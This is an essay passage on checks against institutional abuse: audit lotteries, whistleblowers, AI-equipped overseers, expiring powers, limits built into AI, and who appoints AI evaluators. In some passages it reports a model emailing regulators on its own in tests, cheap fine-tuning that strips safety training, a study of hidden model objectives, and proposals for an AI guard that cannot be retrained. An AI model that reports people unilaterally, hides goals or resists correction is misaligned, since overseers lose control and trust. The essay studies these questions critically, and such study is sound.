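Even a well-designed test is useless if the institution can refuse it or dismiss the tester. Every check has some weakness of this kind, but some are much harder to disable unnoticed.

### Random audits

Random audits have better experimental support than most checks. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each building a road with government money. Before construction began, he told a randomly chosen group of villages that the central audit agency would certainly inspect their project. The other villages had about a 4% chance of inspection.

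After the roads were finished, engineers dug samples from them to measure the materials, and surveyors checked local prices and asked villagers what they had earned. On average, 24% of the money that villages reported spending was missing. The certainty of an audit cut the missing share by about eight percentage points. Prosecutions were rare, but auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, where officials had to face their neighbours.

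Almost 20% of the money still went missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. Olken suggests that this was partly because the auditors mostly found procedural faults, which don't prove theft. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, so some of the corruption may have moved to where auditors weren't looking. An audit of paperwork would be even weaker if AI had prepared the documents. The engineers' samples would be as useful as ever, because a receipt invented by software doesn't change how much gravel is in the road.

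Public monitoring worked less well. Invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money raised attendance by about 40% but had no measurable effect on total losses. Anonymous comment forms reduced losses only where schools handed them out, which kept the village government from steering the forms to its supporters.

Brazil has used random audits nationwide since 2003. The federal comptroller's office picks municipalities in a public draw held alongside the national lottery, then randomly selects which projects to inspect. Auditors are harder to bribe because they win their jobs in a competitive exam, earn high salaries and work in teams. They publish their reports online and send them to prosecutors, police, courts and the local legislature.

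Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016) found in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* that corruption was about 8% lower in municipalities that had been audited before than in those facing their first audit. An earlier audit also made legal action about 20% more likely. They estimate that fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the fall in corruption, so the audits worked mainly because prosecutors and judges acted on them. An audit may change little if nobody acts on its findings. Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that senior municipal officials stayed in office even after audits found strong evidence of corruption.

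A government can weaken an audit lottery by drawing fewer names, and the draw would look just as fair. In an appendix, Ash, Galletta and Giommoni count 340 audits in Brazil in 2004 and 120 in 2012. With about 5,500 eligible municipalities, a mayor's chance of at least one audit in a four-year term would be about 22% at the 2004 rate and 8% at the 2012 rate.

AI could make up for some of the lost audits. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025) trained a model to predict corruption from municipal budgets. In their simulations, audits targeted by the model found almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the same number of random audits. But whoever controls the model could keep an ally off the list, and mayors could learn which budget lines make an audit more likely. An audit office could use the model to choose most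 of its audits and a lottery to choose the rest, which would also give it unbiased data for checking the model.

Badly designed audits can make things worse. Chilean auditors ran more than twice as many checks on purchases made by auction as on comparable direct contracts, and found twice as many infractions. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, found that after being audited, agencies held fewer auctions, and small, local and existing suppliers won more of the contracts. Officials had learned to avoid auctions because they had the most steps to get wrong, even though they were also the most competitive procedure.

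In Indonesia and Brazil, the central government audited villages and towns. A national government has nobody above it to order an audit or punish any wrongdoing that auditors find. An audit lottery could constrain it only if the government couldn't change the lottery law by itself and the reports went to several bodies it didn't control.

### Employees who speak up

Employees often come across wrongdoing in their ordinary work, without needing an auditor's budget or authority. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees exposed 17% of them, the media and industry-specific regulators 13% each, external auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, 7%. The cases ended in settlements, so some may have been mistakes rather than fraud. The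 employee figure may also be too low, because some employees may have secretly tipped off the people who got the credit.

Of the employees who identified themselves when they exposed a case, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, they stayed anonymous. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the legal protection Congress introduced in 2002 brought more employees forward.

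Financial rewards did seem to encourage employees to report fraud. People who report fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers, and such claims are common in healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) therefore recommended extending these rewards to other corporate fraud. Such rewards don't suit abuses of power, though. A clerk who reveals that a tax office audits only the opposition's donors exposes a serious abuse, but the government recovers no money to share.

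Staff at AI companies have patchy whistleblower protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that no single federal law covers whistleblowers, and that most state laws protect only people who report illegal acts. Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal. California's SB 53 protects some safety warnings, but only those about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed which employees the law covers.

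The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one has broken a law. The bill lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Its main sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried to speed it through in September, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

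The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows what such a law could add. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes one of them, Mikita Balesni, who says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI denies punishing them for this. The Senate bill would bar contracts that force such disputes into private arbitration, so a court could look at the evidence.

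Legal protection for whistleblowers doesn't help once software has replaced the employees who could report wrongdoing. AI could report it instead. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote to regulators or journalists in tests where researchers gave it access to email, evidence of fraud and instructions to act boldly. In its current constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to rule out unauthorised reporting to outsiders for now, because it thinks that Claude's judgement isn't good enough and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

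Barring AI models from reporting suspected wrongdoing to outsiders on their own is a sensible precaution. If a model read a million files a year and wrongly suspected fraud in one in a thousand, it would accuse a thousand innocent people. But an agency that replaces a clerk with Claude loses someone who might have called a journalist, and Claude can at most refuse to take part. A legislature could require government AI systems to send their suspicions to an inspector outside the agency, who would investigate before accusing anyone. The agency's head would then try to control the inspector's appointment or the settings that determine what the system reports.

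### Overseers with AI of their own

A parliament that reviews documents without AI can't keep up with a ministry that uses AI to write them. Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Caputo proposes three changes to American administrative law so that courts can use such expertise. An agency would keep a dossier on the purpose, tests and versions of each AI system behind its decisions. A large enough change to the model would count as a change to the rule it applies, so the agency would have to follow the procedure for changing a rule. Courts would defer to an agency if it had audited its AI to a set standard, instead of deferring to its expertise as they used to.

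The second of these changes would close a gap, since an agency could otherwise tighten its eligibility rules by installing an update. Deferring to audits is riskier. American judges came to treat the existence of an equal-opportunity office as a sign that an employer didn't discriminate, and they could make the same mistake with an audit certificate. To avoid it, they would need to ask who chose the auditor and whether anyone had repeated a sample of the tests.

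An overseer that buys its AI from a different supplier also gains less independence than it might expect. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. If a ministry's AI and an auditor's AI each miss 10% of faults independently, 1% of faults will get past both. If the auditor's AI instead misses 60% of the faults the ministry's AI misses, 6% will get past both. So an overseer should keep some people who can work without either system, and some evidence that comes from neither.

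The overseer also needs to keep its tests secret. Peterson's safeguards limit how often leaders can resubmit a draft and keep a policy's reviewers apart from the people who carry it out. They would do little good if the ministry could buy the reviewer's model and test drafts on it in private.

A legislature that relies on its own experts can lose them through an ordinary budget vote. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and staffed it with scientists and engineers. Congress closed the office in 1995 by cutting off its funding, without a president having to intervene.

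In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes having a separate branch of government supervise government AI, an idea borrowed from the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen. Taiwan has such a branch, the Control Yuan, which can investigate and impeach officials. A branch is harder to abolish than an office, but the Control Yuan had no members between 2005 and 2008 because the legislature would not act on the president's nominees. Requiring members to stay until they are replaced would prevent such a gap, but it would also let a leader keep friendly members by blocking their successors.

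### Powers that expire

One safeguard against checks failing unnoticed is to put a time limit on an institution's powers. For example, a legislature could authorise an agency to use AI to decide claims for three years, after which the permission would lapse unless the legislature renewed it.

Expiry dates have a discouraging record in the United States. When 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act came up for renewal in 2005 and 2006, Congress made 14 of them permanent. Under a 1976 law, national emergencies end after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in November 1979 every year since. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019. When Congress let Section 702 lapse, collection continued.

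The Iran emergency shows why whoever holds a power should not be the one who renews it. Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) proposes that emergency powers lapse every few months unless the legislature extends them by a growing majority, first 60%, then 70%, then 80%. Orbán's party held 68% of the seats after 2010, so it could have won the 60% vote alone but not the 70% vote. But its two-thirds majority would also have allowed it to remove the rule by amending the constitution.

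If the benefits agency has lost the people who used to decide claims, letting its permission to use the AI system lapse would stop payments to everyone who depends on them, and no legislature would dare do that. An expiry date is credible only if the agency keeps enough trained staff, or a second supplier, to carry on without the system. The agency could show this by running one office without the system for a month before each renewal vote.

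### Limits inside the AI

Officials can check a powerful institution by refusing illegal orders, and AI agents that replace them could do the same. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and argue that governments should not be allowed to use them in important roles. The idea is appealing because a legislature makes the law in public, so neither the developer nor the president chooses the limits alone.

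An AI system that followed the law would have stopped some of the abuses in this field, perhaps including Robodebt, if it had understood the tribunal's rulings. It would have done very little in Hungary, because Orbán's majority could make almost anything legal, and an obedient, law-following assistant would have drafted every amendment.

Anthropic's constitution describes Claude as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and asks it to refuse to take part, as a soldier or official might. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. The constitution adds that laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power, so Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on what the law requires. It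 places an absolute ban only on the most extreme cases, such as helping someone seize total control over society, and leaves the rest to Claude's judgement.

OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation and human agency among the others. Within OpenAI's boundaries, its models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want. Versions from 2025 said that OpenAI would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. Relying on instructions leaves a model less room to impose its own politics, which is reassuring if the minister giving the instructions is honest. But in a benefits agency, the minister, the legislature and the claimant may want different things,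 and somebody has to decide whose intent the model should follow.

The companies can rewrite these documents whenever they like. Anthropic says that its constitution is for its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so the public text may not describe the version that a security agency uses. Anyone who can retrain a model can also remove its limits. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, was enough to strip most of its safety training. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that users can similarly train the safeguards out of current open models. Forethought therefore wants security strong enough to stop even a company's senior executives from accessing a version without safeguards.

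Outsiders also need a way to check that a model follows its published rules. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer can, and failed. A regulator with only a customer's access would probably fail too, and at present the companies decide who gets more access.

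### Who appoints the evaluators

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a similar law in November.

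| Proposal | Who would examine the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The regulator, with outside verifiers in the July version | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator | Advanced models would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
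| Amodei's plan | Outside testers, and evaluators inside the companies | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |

Evaluators who work for the government don't depend on an AI company for their pay, which removes the worst problem with Gujarat's old auditors. But they would depend on the president, who appoints the commerce secretary with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the secretary at any time. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter*, Congress would probably struggle to protect the head of a new regulator from dismissal, too. Caputo describes a new category of career civil servants whom the administration can dismiss at will, which could include evaluators if their work counted as policy. Congress could also refuse to fund the regulator.

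A president with this much influence could use it against a company that refuses an order. A power to block new models would have been a stronger weapon against Anthropic than the supply-chain laws were, and an official could have justified blocking a model as a safety measure.

Private evaluators would be harder for a president to remove. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have had "independent verification organizations" review the companies (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Evaluators chosen and paid by the companies would have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat. The regulator could instead assign evaluators at random and pay them from a levy on all developers, so that an evaluator would lose its work only if it displeased two different parties.

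State governments could be a further check, since the president can't dismiss a state attorney general. Saxena reports that the wider House package would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build models. The three proposals from December would leave stronger state laws in force. Following several sets of rules costs companies more, but capturing one regulator wouldn't be enough to escape oversight.

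David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Stigler's theory supports some suspicion. If compliance costs $50 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue from a company with $50 billion in revenue and half from one with $100 million. Exempting small developers would remove most of this advantage. A compulsory wait would also fall hardest on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, though a rule that slows every leading company equally would help whichever is ahead stay ahead. Anthropic's support for a law doesn't prove that the law serves Anthropic, but it is a good reason for someone else to set the thresholds.

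The other objection is that such laws would entrench the state. Leicht expects the US government to take control of leading AI on security grounds, and points out that it could then use the most advanced systems to monitor everyone else's chips and research, which would help it keep that control. He accepts that the security risks are real, so he doesn't want the government to stay out. He wants power split between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outside bodies. By that standard, the December proposals share a weakness, because each puts the main regulator inside one executive department.

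### AI as the guard

Some people who work on AI safety think that all such arrangements will eventually fail, and that well-designed AI should itself guard against human tyranny. If machines replace soldiers, somebody has to command the machines. A president with sole command could stage a coup, and three leaders who had to agree could divide the country between them. They propose making military AI loyal to democratic government itself, so that it would refuse anyone's order to overturn an election.

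Bolder versions would let an AI system stand for president, or give every citizen an AI delegate that negotiates and votes as the citizen would after thousands of hours of study. Critics call the general idea "handoverism". Its defenders want AI to hold power only because it would serve people better, and they distinguish this from the view that AI should replace humanity. They see government as a service, and think that people who would let a safer machine collect their rubbish should be willing to consider letting one make their laws.

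In his reply to the Axios report about handing decisions to AI, which the newsletter thezvi reprints, Amodei argues that people should not give up self-government for efficiency, even if AI would make better and faster decisions. He says defenders of autocracy have promised such decisions since ancient times, and the answer to them applies "word for word" to government by AI. He accepts that AI will carry out larger tasks by itself, such as designing a drug. The AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak also want people to stay in control. Barak hopes that trustworthy AI systems can monitor the others and stay ahead of them, but doesn't think the current path will achieve this.

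thezvi dislikes handing over power but thinks its opponents have no better plan. In his view, every alternative he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all. That is a serious challenge to anyone who expects such AI soon. It matters less for a benefits agency in 2026, where people can still do the work and an election can still change who runs it.

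Better engineering also wouldn't settle whether people should be able to retrain the proposed guard. An aspiring tyrant will try to control any retraining, but if nobody can retrain the guard, its mistakes become permanent and people will have an artificial ruler they can't overrule in place of a human one.

Hungary shows how hard the guard's job would be. A guard trained to spot the warning signs of autocracy might well have refused to help with the Seventeenth Amendment, leaving Orbán's appointees in office. Training it to trust election winners instead would have let the amendment through, but the guard would also have helped Orbán in 2011. Whoever trained it would have decided a question that Hungarian constitutional experts were uneasy about.

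A narrower guard would avoid most of these disputes. It could refuse only orders to use force against peaceful civilians or to block a certified election result, and otherwise obey the elected government. Testers could rehearse these cases in advance, but not every possible constitutional change. If the guard wrongly refused an order, human soldiers and officials could still carry it out, provided the government had kept enough of them.
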